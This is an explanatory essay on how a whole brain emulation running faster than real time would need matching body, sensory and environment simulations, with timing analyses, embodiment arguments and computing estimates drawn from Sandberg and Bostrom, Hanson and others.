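# Body, senses and environment for a brain emulation that runs faster than real time

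## The parts of a brain emulation and why their speeds must match

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal causal workings of one particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the best-known technical plan, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out what a team would have to scan, interpret and compute. In its terms, a simulation copies a system's outward results, while an emulation also copies the internal dynamics behind them. The paper counts an emulation as successful if it produces the same outward behaviour as the original, "possibly with a speed difference".

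That speed difference is the subject here. A computer need not run a model of a brain at the pace of living tissue. The speed factor, s, is the number of seconds of brain activity that the computer works through in one second of clock time, meaning time in the physical world outside the machine. At s = 1 the emulation runs in real time. At s = 1000 one hour on the clock holds a thousand hours of brain activity, or nearly six weeks. Time as the emulated brain's own activity measures it is subjective time. (The phrase implies nothing about consciousness. It is a count of how much brain activity the machine has computed.)

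Existing models run slower than real time. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* identifies a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China as the nearest thing to a model of a whole human brain. It covered 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors and ran at 1/120 of real time, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. The researchers had to guess most of the wiring from a coarse MRI scan, so the simulation was not an emulation in the sense above.

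### Brain, body and surroundings

A brain model on its own has no sensory input and no body to move. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore describe a system of three programs. The brain emulator computes the brain and closely linked subsystems such as its chemistry. It sends out motor signals and receives sensory signals, perhaps along with data on the body's state, such as glucose levels. The body simulator models the body. It converts the motor signals into muscle contractions, or directly into movement, and computes the signals that the eyes, skin, muscles and inner ear would send back. The environment simulator models the surroundings and how they respond to the body. Supervising software divides computing power among the three, makes backups and handles security.

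A hardware body can replace most of the simulation of the body and its surroundings. The brain emulator then controls a robot, or a biological body through nerve-computer interfaces, and the body simulator only has to translate between neural activity and physical signals. The computer can be outside the body. The physical world supplies the surroundings, so no one has to program them, but it runs only in real time.

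An emulation in a wholly simulated world can still interact with the real one. Sandberg and Bostrom think the environment simulator is the most convenient place to exchange information between the two. For example, a simulated wall could display a picture from a real camera, and a simulated switch could operate a real one. Pictures and sounds can also go directly into the body model, where they would work much like augmented reality. Sending signals straight into the emulated brain is harder, because they would have to make sense as neural activity.

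Sandberg and Bostrom use two standards for how good the simulated body and surroundings have to be. An adequate simulation gives the brain enough input of the right kind for it to function and act, and for outsiders to assess its state. A convincing simulation is hard or impossible to tell from reality. In 2008 they thought game engines with built-in physics probably already met the first standard, at least for sight and sound. The second might matter only for the long-term mental well-being of emulated humans or other mammals, who could find a merely adequate world confining. Even a convincing world need not be accurate in every detail. They cite an experiment in which people failed to notice a 20% change in an object's length when they weren't paying attention to the object, and a 3% change when they were.

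Both standards include a timing condition. Sandberg and Bostrom worked out what the senses require assuming the brain runs in real time, and added that a slower brain would need its environment slowed by the same factor. A faster brain needs its environment sped up by the same factor, because otherwise a highly detailed room can fail to be even adequate.

### Reaching for a cup

Suppose an emulated person reaches for a cup on a table, with all three programs running at s = 1. The environment simulator computes the light coming off the cup. The body simulator converts that light into activity in the retina and sends the result to the brain emulator, which computes the perception of the cup, the decision to reach for it and the motor signals. The body simulator then uses those signals to simulate the shoulder and arm muscles contracting, and the arm starts to swing.

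Two streams of signals now return to the brain. One comes entirely from the body simulator, where simulated sensors in the muscles and tendons register stretch and load, and so give the brain the arm's position. The other passes through the environment simulator, which uses the arm's new position to recompute how the hand looks against the cup and to check whether the fingers have made contact. If the hand is drifting to the left, the brain corrects it. When the fingers touch the cup, the physics engine calculates the forces between them, the body simulator turns those forces into touch signals, and the brain tightens the grip. If the cup is fuller than it looked, the arm sags a little, the muscle sensors register the extra load, and the brain sends stronger motor signals.

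The brain, body and environment form a closed loop in which the brain's output changes its next input, so programmers cannot solve the speed problem by preparing all the sensory input in advance. They could compute a film overnight and play it to the emulated eyes at any speed. But the feel of a cup depends on how the hand closed on it a moment earlier, so the simulators cannot compute it until the brain has acted.

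### A fast brain with a real-time body

In round figures, the reach lasts half a second, and the first useful feedback about it should arrive within 0.1 seconds. If the brain runs at s = 1000 while the body and the room stay in real time, the movement takes 500 subjective seconds, a little over eight minutes, and the feedback arrives after 100 subjective seconds instead of 0.1. One subjective second after the motor signals go out, the arm has had only a millisecond to move.

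The mismatch also affects outgoing signals. A burst of motor activity that lasts 0.2 seconds in brain time takes only 0.2 milliseconds of real time. Muscle needs tens of milliseconds to build up force, so a faithful real-time model of the arm would barely respond before the burst ended. The result is probably worse than a slow-motion reach, because the arm may never complete the reach unless an intermediate program stretches out the commands.

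Sensory input also becomes intermittent. Sandberg and Bostrom discuss interactive vision at 30 frames a second and note that realistic touch may need updates in the kilohertz range. For a brain at s = 1000, 30 frames a second is one frame every 33 subjective seconds, and a thousand touch updates a second is one per subjective second.

In general, what matters is the ratio between the two speeds. Let r be the real-time factor of the body and surroundings, meaning the seconds of their activity that pass in one second of clock time. An event that ought to last D seconds then lasts

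D × s / r

subjective seconds. If r equals s, the fraction is 1 and the brain gets its signals on time, however fast or slow the whole system runs by the clock. If s is much larger than r, the world seems to freeze.

If s is much smaller than r, the world moves too fast for the emulated brain, which is the case that concerned Sandberg and Bostrom. They expected that if computing power ran short, early emulations would run slower than living brains and would have trouble interacting with the physical world in real time. At the Fudan simulation's speed of 1/120 of real time, a robot arm's half-second reach would last about four subjective milliseconds and end before the brain model could respond. Sandberg and Bostrom's remedy of slowing the environment works only if the environment is simulated.

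Distance also begins to matter as s increases. The shortest signal delay across a living brain is about a millisecond, so Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that the processors of a real-time emulation must lie within 300 km of one another, the distance light travels in that time. At s = 1000 the same reasoning gives a limit of 300 metres. The body and environment simulators can tolerate longer delays, since feedback from the arm may take a tenth of a subjective second, but at s = 1000 that is a tenth of a millisecond of real time. Light can travel 30 km in that time, counting both directions, and the simulators must also do their computing within it.

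### What is at the other end of the loop

The loop may run through a simulated world, physical objects, or other people, and how far r can be raised depends on which.

In a simulated world, r depends on computing power. An operator with enough of it can speed up the arm, the table and the cup along with the brain, so the reach feels the same at s = 1000 as at s = 1. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating the body and senses takes a small fraction of the computing that the brain itself requires. A simulated world, however, contains only what its makers knew how to put into it. That is enough for drinking from a cup, but a chemist learns something new from a simulated reaction only if the model has the chemistry right.

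For physical objects r is 1, and extra computing does not change it. A dropped cup takes the same time to reach the floor however fast the emulation runs. In his blog post *Fast Em Bosses*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that emulations in charge of physical systems would run at speeds that suit those systems. His model is the human body, whose small movable parts have natural periods of a fraction of a second. Human reaction times are about the same length, because quicker reactions would help only occasionally and would use too many resources. A smaller robot body has shorter natural periods and so would suit a faster brain.

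Ordinary people also live at r = 1. Unlike handling a cup, conversation has turns, so an emulation might do other work while it waits, but the person still needs the same number of seconds to hear a question and answer it. Hanson expects emulations that talk often with humans to run at close to human speed. When two emulations with different speeds talk, the slower one could move to faster hardware for the length of the conversation.

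*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an economy in which most emulations work in virtual offices, where their surroundings can run fast enough to match them. If emulations instead spent much of their day at laboratory benches, on building sites or on telephone calls to humans, the same speed would benefit them less.

### How fast an emulation might run

The typical emulation in Hanson's book runs at s = 1000. His chapter *Variations* puts the common speed within a factor of four of that, or about 250 to 4,000, though the first emulations run near human speed. He bases the figure mostly on economics. In *Researcher Returns Diminish* he argues that emulations would run fast enough to fit a subjective career of a century or more into the time the economy takes to double, so that their training stays relevant until they retire. He thinks the economy would double every few weeks, and at s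 = 1000 a subjective century lasts 36.5 days. Communication delays favor lower speeds, because faster minds notice delays over shorter distances, which makes it harder to work with others across a large city. A reader who doubts that the economy would double every few weeks has less reason to assume s = 1000.

Hanson bases his higher figure, a million, on hardware speeds. Because a brain does so much in parallel, he expects the cost of running an emulation to rise in proportion to its speed over a wide range. In the chapter *Scales*, he estimates the top of that range in two ways. The first compares signal speeds. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals on circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, which is at least a million times faster. The second compares reaction times. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits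 switch about ten billion times faster than that. If a parallel program could compute one neuron's firing in 10,000 switching cycles, the emulation would run about a million times faster than the brain. Both estimates assume that energy and cooling are cheap enough to make such circuits worth using. The writer Keith Henson, whom Hanson quotes in *Henson On Ems*, also reached a million, by assigning the brain an equivalent clock rate of about 200 Hz and comparing it with a 200 MHz processor.

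An owner can also save money by running an emulation more slowly. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) reports Hanson's argument that halving an emulation's speed halves its computing cost but leaves its memory cost unchanged, so slowing it further saves little once memory is the main expense. His middle estimate for that point was a ten-billionth of human speed.

An informal 2026 estimate for present-day hardware gives a far lower ceiling of about 5. It assumes about 20,000 top-end graphics processors, the number needed to hold the synapses in memory, with about 4.3 million neurons on each. The processors must update every neuron for each 0.1 milliseconds of brain time and then synchronise before the next step. The neuron updates alone take about 11 microseconds per step. At s = 5, each step must finish within 20 microseconds, which leaves some time for communication. At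 s = 10, the limit is 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the updates.

The low figure is for chips that exist, in a fleet of fixed size, and the million is for specialised machines that nobody has designed, so the two can both be right. For an emulation with a real-time arm, the three speeds would have these effects:

| | s = 5 | s = 1000 | s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective length of a half-second reach | 2.5 seconds | 8 minutes 20 seconds | 5.8 days |
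| Subjective wait for feedback due in 0.1 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 100 seconds | 28 hours |
| Subjective length of one clock hour | 5 hours | 6 weeks | 114 years |
| Distance light travels in 0.1 subjective seconds | 6,000 km | 30 km | 30 metres |

Even at s = 5, the first feedback from the arm arrives half a subjective second after the command, when a living person would already be holding the cup.

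## How much of a body the brain needs

An arm provides only a small part of the input a brain gets from its body. Blood brings hormones and sugar, the inner ear senses tilts of the head, and nerves carry signals from the heart, lungs and gut. Simulating all of this in full detail at a thousand times normal speed would waste computation if the brain could manage with less. As a rule of thumb, a signal that changes with each movement has to come from a working simulation, while one that drifts over minutes or hours can often come from a simple formula or even a constant.

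### Signals that change with every movement

The eyes jump from point to point several times a second, and each jump changes nearly everything that the retina sends to the brain. Sandberg told Gizmodo that projecting patterns onto the visual cortex would not reproduce ordinary seeing, because people have to move their eyes to see. The environment simulator therefore needs the direction of gaze before it can compute the next image. But Sandberg and Bostrom point out that it need only compute what the retina can pick up, which is fine detail at the centre of gaze and much less around it.

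A designer can leave out more of the anatomy for hearing. The outer ear's shape alters a sound according to its direction, which helps people tell where the sound comes from. Sandberg thinks audio processing could reproduce this effect without a mechanical model of the ear. The sound still has to come from the simulated scene and change when the head turns. The timing has to be precise, because a sound from one side reaches the far ear only about 0.6 milliseconds after the near one.

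Simulating touch requires the forces on the skin and the vibrations that arise when a finger slides over a surface or a tool hits something. Without those vibrations, Sandberg says, people lose much of their sense of what an object is. A program that computes how surfaces vibrate when they collide can supply both the sound and the feel. Heat and pain are easier to simulate. Sandberg and Bostrom would give every object a temperature and trigger the pain receptors when a force or temperature becomes excessive. They doubt that anyone needs the pain of simulated inflammation.

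Balance, like limb position, comes entirely from the body simulator. It is one of the simplest senses to simulate because it depends on the motion of fluid in the canals of the inner ear and the pull of gravity on two small organs beside them. The simulator could not send a constant signal for either sense, because a brain that receives the same limb signals whatever it does cannot correct its movements.

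Smell and taste change more slowly, and an early emulation of a human could probably do without them, though it would enjoy food less. Eating combines taste, smell and texture, so simulating it believably may need unusually detailed physics. The importance of each sense varies by species, and Sandberg gives the example of a virtual mouse, whose life would be impaired without a good sense of smell.

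### Signals from inside the body

At rest, a person's heart beats about once a second, and they take a breath about every four seconds. Both rates rise with exertion and fear, and the brain registers the change. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, relatively simple models can already simulate blood oxygen accurately, and one of these might be enough to connect exertion with the state of the brain. In that case, an emulation would need a pulse and a breathing rhythm that respond to what it is doing, but it would not need simulated heart valves.

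Emotion is the main reason to give an emulation more of a body. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposes that bodily responses help guide decisions, and Sandberg gave Gizmodo the example of a nervous stomach. He said the fluttering signals fear to parts of the brain that have not yet registered it, so an emulation without it would feel scared in a different way. A designer could add the flutter as a pattern on the gut's nerves without simulating the gut, and Sandberg would leave out the mechanics of "every inch of intestine" and the entire spleen. He is less sure about leaving out gut bacteria, which may affect mood and anxiety. He suggests that people change their own gut bacteria before uploading and see what happens.

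The body is also the brain's chemical environment, supplying nutrients, hormones, salts, dissolved gases and possibly immune signals. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the human body contains about 2,000 to 2,500 kinds of small molecule, and say that their levels mostly change no faster than about once a second. Simulating a few thousand slowly changing quantities takes little computation compared with simulating billions of neurons. The chemical model would need more computation if it also had to include interactions between proteins. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an estimate of about 650,000 of these. Sandberg expects the main difficulty with hormones to be finding out what controls their production, since simulating their levels is easy once that is known.

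Even slow body signals must be sped up by the same factor as the brain. Suppose blood sugar takes half an hour to rise after a meal. If the chemistry model ran in real time while the brain ran at s = 1000, the rise would take about three subjective weeks.

Emulated neurons burn no sugar, so a constant glucose level could not starve them, but it could still have side effects. Sandberg notes that a rise in blood glucose tends to improve memory, and that life might feel different with glucose and oxygen always at their best levels, or without adenosine, which builds up and makes people tired. A cycle of simulated light and a slowly rising tiredness signal may be enough for the daily rhythm, as long as both follow subjective time. At s = 1000, a subjective day lasts 86 seconds of clock time, so an emulation that saw only real daylight would have about 16 subjective months of day followed by 16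 months of night.

The table gives rough timescales for each signal. The last column is a judgement about what would be adequate, not convincing.

| Signal | Typical timescale | The same interval at s = 1000 | What probably suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 33 milliseconds per frame | 33 microseconds | Full computation from gaze and scene |
| Hearing | 0.6 milliseconds between the ears | 0.6 microseconds | Computed sound, with a filter in place of the outer ear |
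| Touch | 1 millisecond | 1 microsecond | Full computation from contact forces |
| Limb position | Tens of milliseconds | Tens of microseconds | Full computation from the body model |
| Balance | Tens of milliseconds | Tens of microseconds | A small model of the inner ear |
| Heart and lungs | 1 to 4 seconds | 1 to 4 milliseconds | A rhythm that responds to effort and fear |
| Gut | Minutes to hours | A fraction of a second to several seconds | Signals for hunger, fullness and nerves |
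| Hormones | Seconds to minutes or longer | Milliseconds to tenths of a second or longer | One level per hormone, with rules for its release |
| Nutrients | Seconds to hours | Milliseconds to seconds | A constant, or a simple curve after meals |
| Daily rhythm | 24 hours | 86 seconds | Cycles of light and tiredness |

### The spinal cord

Most signals between the brain and the body below the neck pass through the spinal cord, which does more than relay them. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that its neurons learn, and that the networks responsible for standing and stepping are too flexible to be hard-wired. A scan that stopped at the base of the skull would miss whatever the cord had learned about controlling the body.

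One remedy is to attach a generic spinal cord and let it adapt to the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom think, based on how long rehabilitation takes, that this could last subjective months, during which the simulated body would be essentially paralysed. If the body runs as fast as the brain, three subjective months at s = 1000 take only a little over two hours of real time. With a robot body, each attempt at a step takes as long as it would for a patient, so three months of training would take three months of real time. An emulation that stayed at s = 1000 would live through 250 subjective years in that time, so it would do better to slow down to s = 1 until it could walk.

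Scanning the person's own spinal cord avoids the problem. The cord has about 13.5 million neurons, roughly a ten-thousandth of the number in the brain, so including it adds almost no work to scanning or simulation. Sandberg and Bostrom raise a similar concern about the retina and the clusters of nerve cells that help control the internal organs.

### The argument for a detailed body

Some philosophers and scientists would say that all these shortcuts underrate the body. A neuroscientist and a philosopher, Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, make the case through an old thought experiment in which surgeons remove a brain, keep it alive in a vat and wire its nerves to a computer that supplies the usual signals. People who tell the story tend to assume that the brain's mental life would carry on as before. Cosmelli and Thompson ask what the vat would have to do, and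 argue roughly as follows:

1. What a brain needs at any instant depends on what it is doing at that instant, so whatever supports it must respond to it.
2. Much of the brain's activity regulates the body, and a person's basic sense of self depends on that regulation.
3. What the senses deliver depends on how the brain moves the eyes, head and limbs.
4. A vat that met all these demands would regulate itself, obey the brain and interact with the outside world, and would therefore be a substitute body.

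Active neurons release substances that regulate nearby blood vessels, so blood supply follows neural activity. The brain can also raise blood sugar by prompting the adrenal glands to release cortisol and adrenalin, and the cortisol then acts back on receptors in the brain. A vat for a living brain would have to keep up with all these changes, but an emulation avoids most of them. Linssen and Lemmens (2016), in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, note that an uploaded brain needs no oxygen or nutrients, so the body's work of feeding and protecting it becomes superfluous. The emulation still has to reproduce the signalling, because hormones such as cortisol change what neurons do. A variable that tracks the cortisol level may be enough, without a simulated adrenal gland.

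The claim about selfhood is more speculative. Cosmelli and Thompson rely on Damasio and another neuroscientist, Jaak Panksepp, who trace a basic form of selfhood to the way the brain maps and regulates the body. Cosmelli and Thompson add that dealing with the environment takes no more than 1% of the brain's energy budget, and infer that the brain's most important task is sustaining its own activity in close connection with the body. The inference looks weak, since the other 99% must also cover remembering, planning and daydreaming. If Damasio and Panksepp are right, though, an emulation would need a steady stream of believable signals about the state of its body, and those signals would have to respond to its commands. A good body simulator could provide them.

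The claim about the senses applies to emulations without any discount. To imitate sight, Cosmelli and Thompson write, a device would have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve in perfect step with the brain's own exploratory eye movements. They also cite research which suggests that the details of a body matter. When experimenters let infant ferrets hear through virtual copies of adult ears, they found that developmental changes in how the auditory cortex represents space seemed to come entirely from changes in the ears. And in a model of how the sea slug *Aplysia* feeds, the muscles respond slowly and according to their recent history, so the nerve signals alone do not settle how the animal will move. A designer who replaces such muscles with springs may get the wrong movement from the right command. (Not always, though. Sandberg and Bostrom mention simulations of swimming lampreys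 whose muscles are springs.)

So the argument succeeds against a brain that passively receives signals, but an emulation plan doesn't have to rely on one. Sandberg and Bostrom's design already includes a body that the brain controls and that sends signals back. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) answers embodiment objections in general in much the same way, arguing that if the body, the environment, the control loops and their timing are part of what matters, the simulation should include them. Timing matters here because a body that responds a thousand times too slowly, however detailed, lacks the tight two-way connection with the brain that Cosmelli and Thompson describe.

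Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, include a living body among the minimal biological requirements for consciousness. They argue that brain and body affect each other so densely that any change in the neurons sets off changes elsewhere, and that experience may have no purely neural basis. Read strictly, this might rule out a conscious emulation whatever its body simulator contained. The argument does not establish how much detail an emulation needs to behave normally. An operator can investigate that by freezing the simulated body's variables, changing the neural ones and observing the behaviour, a test that living tissue does not permit.

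Linssen and Lemmens argue on different grounds that an uploaded person would still need a body, "human-like or otherwise", because human thought cannot exist apart from the brain structures that control a body. They point out that orderly maps of the senses and muscles appear all over the brain, even in the hippocampus and frontal areas, and that low-level visual areas take part in imagery and prediction as well as in seeing. Abstract ideas may also depend on bodily experience. On one theory, people understand prices "going up" because as children they watched water rise in a cup.

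The last step needs more support, because an emulation keeps all of those brain structures and an emulated adult has already had a childhood. The argument makes it plausible that so much circuitry would work badly with nothing to sense or move. But it gives no reason to think that the body must be the original one, and the phrase "human-like or otherwise" allows for a different one.

### The case for a generic body

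*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a technical survey of the field, describes two views on whether an emulation needs a body like its original one. Supporters of the original body say that a person's motor skills are fitted to their limb length, weight distribution and muscle properties, and that hormones and metabolism help to set their temperament, so a different body could impair those skills and change that temperament. The opposing view distinguishes lasting identity, which lies in the memories and personality traits stored in the brain, from passing states such as moods. It holds that people remain who they were after losing limbs or organs or receiving cochlear implants, and that a body is adequate if it completes the feedback loop and the brain can adapt to it.

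To adapt to an unfamiliar body, an emulated brain has to be able to learn, and some proposed emulations could not. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the hardware needed to emulate a human brain using models that leave out long-term changes in the synapses, and they warn that such an emulation would form no new memories. Presumably it could not learn to use an unfamiliar body either. An emulation without these changes may therefore need a more faithful copy of the original body than an emulation that includes them.

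The essay *Embodied Brain* illustrates the point about temperament with someone whose body makes too much insulin and who becomes irritable when their blood sugar falls. A new body with a normal pancreas might make that person calmer. The essay guesses that most people would not feel they had become someone else, any more than they would after starting diazoxide, a drug for the condition. This guess seems right, though a family might see a bigger change than the patient did.

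Sandberg and Bostrom observe that people with spinal injuries, who have lost part of their connection to the body, keep their personal identity. They cite no data, but few would dispute it. This is some evidence that a minimal body would be enough, but it is weaker than it seems, because a person with a severed spinal cord still sees, hears and has a sense of balance. Hormones still reach the brain through the blood, and signals from the heart and gut still reach it through the vagus nerve, which bypasses the cord. Spinal injuries therefore show that a brain can do without a great deal of touch and movement, but they don't show that it can do without a body.

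Amputees provide evidence that the brain does not easily adapt its picture of the body when the body changes. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) reports that 90 to 98% of them feel a vivid phantom limb, which is often painful and can persist for decades. Even people who came to use an artificial limb successfully found it unnatural at first, and one compared it to "fitting a dead thing to your live body". But the same paper mentions that surgery to reconnect nerves brings a prosthesis closer to normal function. Missing nerve signals may therefore account for much of the difficulty, and a body simulator, unlike most artificial limbs, can supply a signal for every nerve fibre in the model.

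Adaptation can be fast when the signals are good. Linssen and Lemmens describe people who steer a robot while watching through its camera and soon feel that they are where the robot is. When an experimenter holds the robot over a cliff, the operators' skin responds as if they were in danger. The feeling is easily disrupted, especially by delay or by a mismatch between where people see an object and where they feel it. Adaptation also depends on the body's shape. Controlling a snake's or a crow's body would require circuits for slithering or flapping that the human nervous system lacks, and Linssen and Lemmens regard adding them as speculative. Sandberg expects even an extra pair of arms to take a fair amount of training.

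The emulation's body can also be something between a copy of the original and a generic one. A technician can measure a person's height, weight and limb lengths before the scan and enter them into a standard body model. This would take almost no effort and would preserve part of the fit between body and skill, which is the strongest reason for copying the original. Muscle properties and individual chemistry are harder to measure, and the emulation would have to adapt to any errors in the model.

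### Sensory deprivation

Without a body that sends signals, an emulated brain would presumably deteriorate. Sandberg and Bostrom, citing a 1966 study by Zubek and MacNeill, write that sensory or motor deprivation appears to cause intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days. Zanichelli and colleagues make the same point but cite Sandberg and Bostrom for it, so their report is not independent evidence. Neither report gives the size or duration of the deficits.

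Volunteers in deprivation experiments also keep their own bodies. They still have a pulse, a breathing rhythm, a sense of where their limbs are and the pressure of whatever they lie on. A brain emulator without a body simulator would have none of these, so "a few days" might be too optimistic.

The faster an emulation runs, the less clock time its operators have to notice a problem. A deficit that takes three subjective days to develop would appear after 14.4 hours of clock time at s = 5, after about 4.3 minutes at s = 1000 and after about a quarter of a second at s = 1,000,000. If a body simulator crashed and an engineer took five minutes to restart it, an emulation at s = 1000 would go without a body for about three and a half subjective days. The obvious precaution is to make the brain emulator pause automatically whenever the body stops. No subjective time passes for a paused brain, so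 the outage would do it no harm.

A real-time robot can cause a milder version of the same problem even when it works properly, because its camera and touch sensors send a brain running at s = 1000 very little input per subjective minute. The emulation would be safer in a simulated body that runs at the brain's speed, with the robot's camera picture displayed in the simulated room.

### Keeping a person well

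Keeping a brain working is the lower standard. Sandberg and Bostrom think an early emulation needs neither all of the original senses nor a fully natural body. Over short periods, in their view, it needs a body and surroundings only to keep the brain functioning. On the evidence above, that probably requires sight or hearing that responds to movement, a body the emulation can feel and control, and internal chemistry within normal limits. A person could be miserable under those conditions and still pass every test of memory and perception.

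It is harder to list what would make such a life tolerable, partly because people differ. Sandberg imagined for Gizmodo an uploaded person who restores the rise in blood sugar after virtual meals because it goes better with the simulated alcohol. He expects new emulations to spend an inordinate amount of time adjusting their bodies, and consultants to make a good living helping them. Linssen and Lemmens worry that an avatar with few abilities, or one that takes great skill to operate, could cause a kind of claustrophobia. An emulated person also needs company, which a body simulator does not provide.

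Problems of this kind may take subjective months or years to develop, whereas the effects of deprivation take days, but at high speed even the slower problems develop quickly in real time. At s = 1000, a subjective year takes less than nine hours, so an operator who asked an emulation once a day how it was feeling would ask only once every 2.7 subjective years.

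## The computing needed for body, senses and surroundings at high speed

An operator who runs a brain emulation a thousand times faster than real time must also simulate its body and surroundings, including the light in the room and the feel of the chair, a thousand times faster. This takes more computing power, which the operator can buy. It also leaves less time to finish each update of the simulated world. Extra processors help much less with this time limit, because each update depends on the result of the previous one.

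### Total computing in real time

Engineers measure computing power in FLOPS, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that a machine can do per second. A GFLOPS is a billion FLOPS and a TFLOPS is a trillion. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing power a body and its surroundings would need at s = 1, mostly by scaling up other people's simulations and estimates.

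Sandberg and Bostrom base their figure for the body on a simulated upper limb with 30 muscles, including tendons and the sheets of tissue around them. The simulation divided the limb into a million small tetrahedra and computed how these deformed. Each frame took 240 seconds on a single processor capable of a few GFLOPS. A whole body has about 600 muscles, so they multiplied by 20 and got a figure on the order of 100 TFLOPS.

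The 100 TFLOPS estimate comes with no frame rate, and the total depends on it. At 3 GFLOPS, 240 seconds of computing is 720 billion operations. The whole body needs twenty times that, or 14.4 trillion operations per frame, so 30 frames a second would take about 430 TFLOPS. A machine with 100 TFLOPS would manage about seven frames a second. Because "a few GFLOPS" is vague, 100 TFLOPS is fair as an order of magnitude, but 430 TFLOPS is the safer figure. An emulation could also do without soft tissue. A 2004 model for ergonomics testing had 200 rigid bones, simplified muscles and over 300 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), and it ran on a normal workstation.

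Vision needs more computing. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2006 estimate by McGuigan of the computing needed to pass a "graphics Turing test", in which viewers cannot tell a computed scene from a real one. The method follows many randomly chosen paths of light as they bounce between surfaces. At 30 pictures a second, it would need 518 to 1,037 TFLOPS, or 17 to 35 trillion operations per picture. Sandberg and Bostrom think this may be too high because it includes full detail across the whole picture.

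A program can simulate sound by solving the equations of vibrating air throughout a room. That takes up to 16 TFLOPS for a room measuring 2 × 2 × 2 metres, and the computing needed grows with the volume, so a living room of 50 cubic metres would need about 100 TFLOPS. Tracing sound along rays or beams, much as a renderer traces light, should take less computing. The simulation also has to generate the sounds objects make when they collide. A basic model of a vibrating surface takes about 0.53 GFLOPS for each point on it, so a cup with 1,000 points would need about half a TFLOPS while it rings. Shortcuts based on what people can hear greatly reduce that.

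Touch has no figure in FLOPS, only the kilohertz update rate, which turns out to matter more than any of the totals.

The body needs 430 TFLOPS, vision 518 to 1,037, and sound in a small room 16, for a total of roughly 960 to 1,480 TFLOPS. Sandberg and Bostrom's own summary gives several hundred TFLOPS for the surroundings and senses without the body. A range of 500 to 1,500 TFLOPS covers both estimates. In 2008 that would have taken up much of the capacity of Roadrunner, a Los Alamos supercomputer that Sandberg and Bostrom credit with 1,700 TFLOPS. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, has a peak of about 83 TFLOPS, so the combined peak of 6 to 18 of these cards now matches that range.

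Graphics software has also improved. Genesis AI's *The role of simulation in scalable robotics* describes the company's renderer, Nyx, as photorealistic and fast enough for real time. This is a developer's account of its own product, and "photorealistic" is a lower standard than fooling a viewer who can move around and look closely. But it suggests that believable vision at s = 1 no longer needs a supercomputer.

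### The cost compared with the brain's

The estimated 500 to 1,500 TFLOPS for the body and its surroundings can be a large or negligible addition, depending on how detailed the brain model is. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a model that lumps neurons into populations needs 10^15 FLOPS, a model of individual spiking neurons needs 10^18, and a model that follows the electrical state of every small section of each neuron needs 10^22. The body and its surroundings would add 50% to 150% to the computing needed for the population model, 0.05% to 0.15% for the spiking model, and practically nothing for the most detailed model.

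Sandberg and Bostrom assume one of the more computationally demanding brain models when they call the computing needed for the surroundings minuscule. That assumption is probably right, because it would be hard to reproduce one particular person with a model that averages over populations of neurons. If such a model were enough, though, the brain would need less computing, and operators would have a strong reason to simplify the surroundings.

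Running faster does not change the comparison. Let W be the computing needed for the body and world at s = 1, and B the computing needed for the brain. At speed s the two costs are s × W and s × B, and

(s × W) / (s × B) = W / B.

At 1000 times real time (s = 1000), the body and world need 0.5 to 1.5 million TFLOPS and a brain of spiking neurons needs a billion, so the body and world still take 0.05% to 0.15% as much computing as the brain. This ratio stays the same as long as both computing requirements grow in proportion to speed. They do if each subjective second contains the same number of updates and coordination takes up no larger a fraction of the machine's computing at high speed than at low speed.

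By the informal estimate for present hardware, the brain needs about 20,000 top-end graphics processors and can run no faster than about s = 5. At that speed, the body and world need 2,500 to 7,500 TFLOPS, the peak of 30 to 90 RTX 4090 cards. Real programs rarely come near the peak. At a tenth of it, the body and world would need roughly 300 to 900 cards, still under 5% of the number needed for the brain.

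Counting only FLOPS may understate the demands of simulating a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory capacity and the links between processors now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than raw processing does. A simulated room and body need little memory compared with the synapses, but their signals must arrive on time. An optic nerve has about a million fibres. Updating each fibre once per subjective millisecond, with one bit to mark whether it fired, takes a billion bits a second for each eye at s = 1, a trillion at s = 1000 and a quadrillion at s = 1,000,000.

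### Time per step

A simulated world advances in small steps, and each step covers a fixed amount of the world's own time. If a step covers h seconds of simulated time and the machine takes c seconds to compute it, the world can run no faster than

s = h / c.

Dividing h by s gives the time per step, which is the clock time the machine has to compute one update if the world is to keep pace with the brain. The table uses 30 pictures a second for vision, 1,000 updates a second for touch, and a typical step of 5 milliseconds for a simulated robot. People hear vibrations up to about 20,000 cycles a second, so a program that computes the motion of the air needs at least 40,000 updates a second.

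| Update | s = 1 | s = 5 | s = 1000 | s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One picture | 33 milliseconds | 6.7 milliseconds | 33 microseconds | 33 nanoseconds |
| One step of a robot's body | 5 milliseconds | 1 millisecond | 5 microseconds | 5 nanoseconds |
| One touch update | 1 millisecond | 200 microseconds | 1 microsecond | 1 nanosecond |
| One update of vibrating air | 25 microseconds | 5 microseconds | 25 nanoseconds | 25 trillionths of a second |

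An ordinary processor running at 3 billion cycles a second completes 600,000 cycles in 200 microseconds, 3,000 in a microsecond and 3 in a nanosecond. Three cycles are about enough for a single multiplication. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so at s = 1,000,000 the circuits that compute a touch would have to fit in a space smaller than that, and in practice much smaller.

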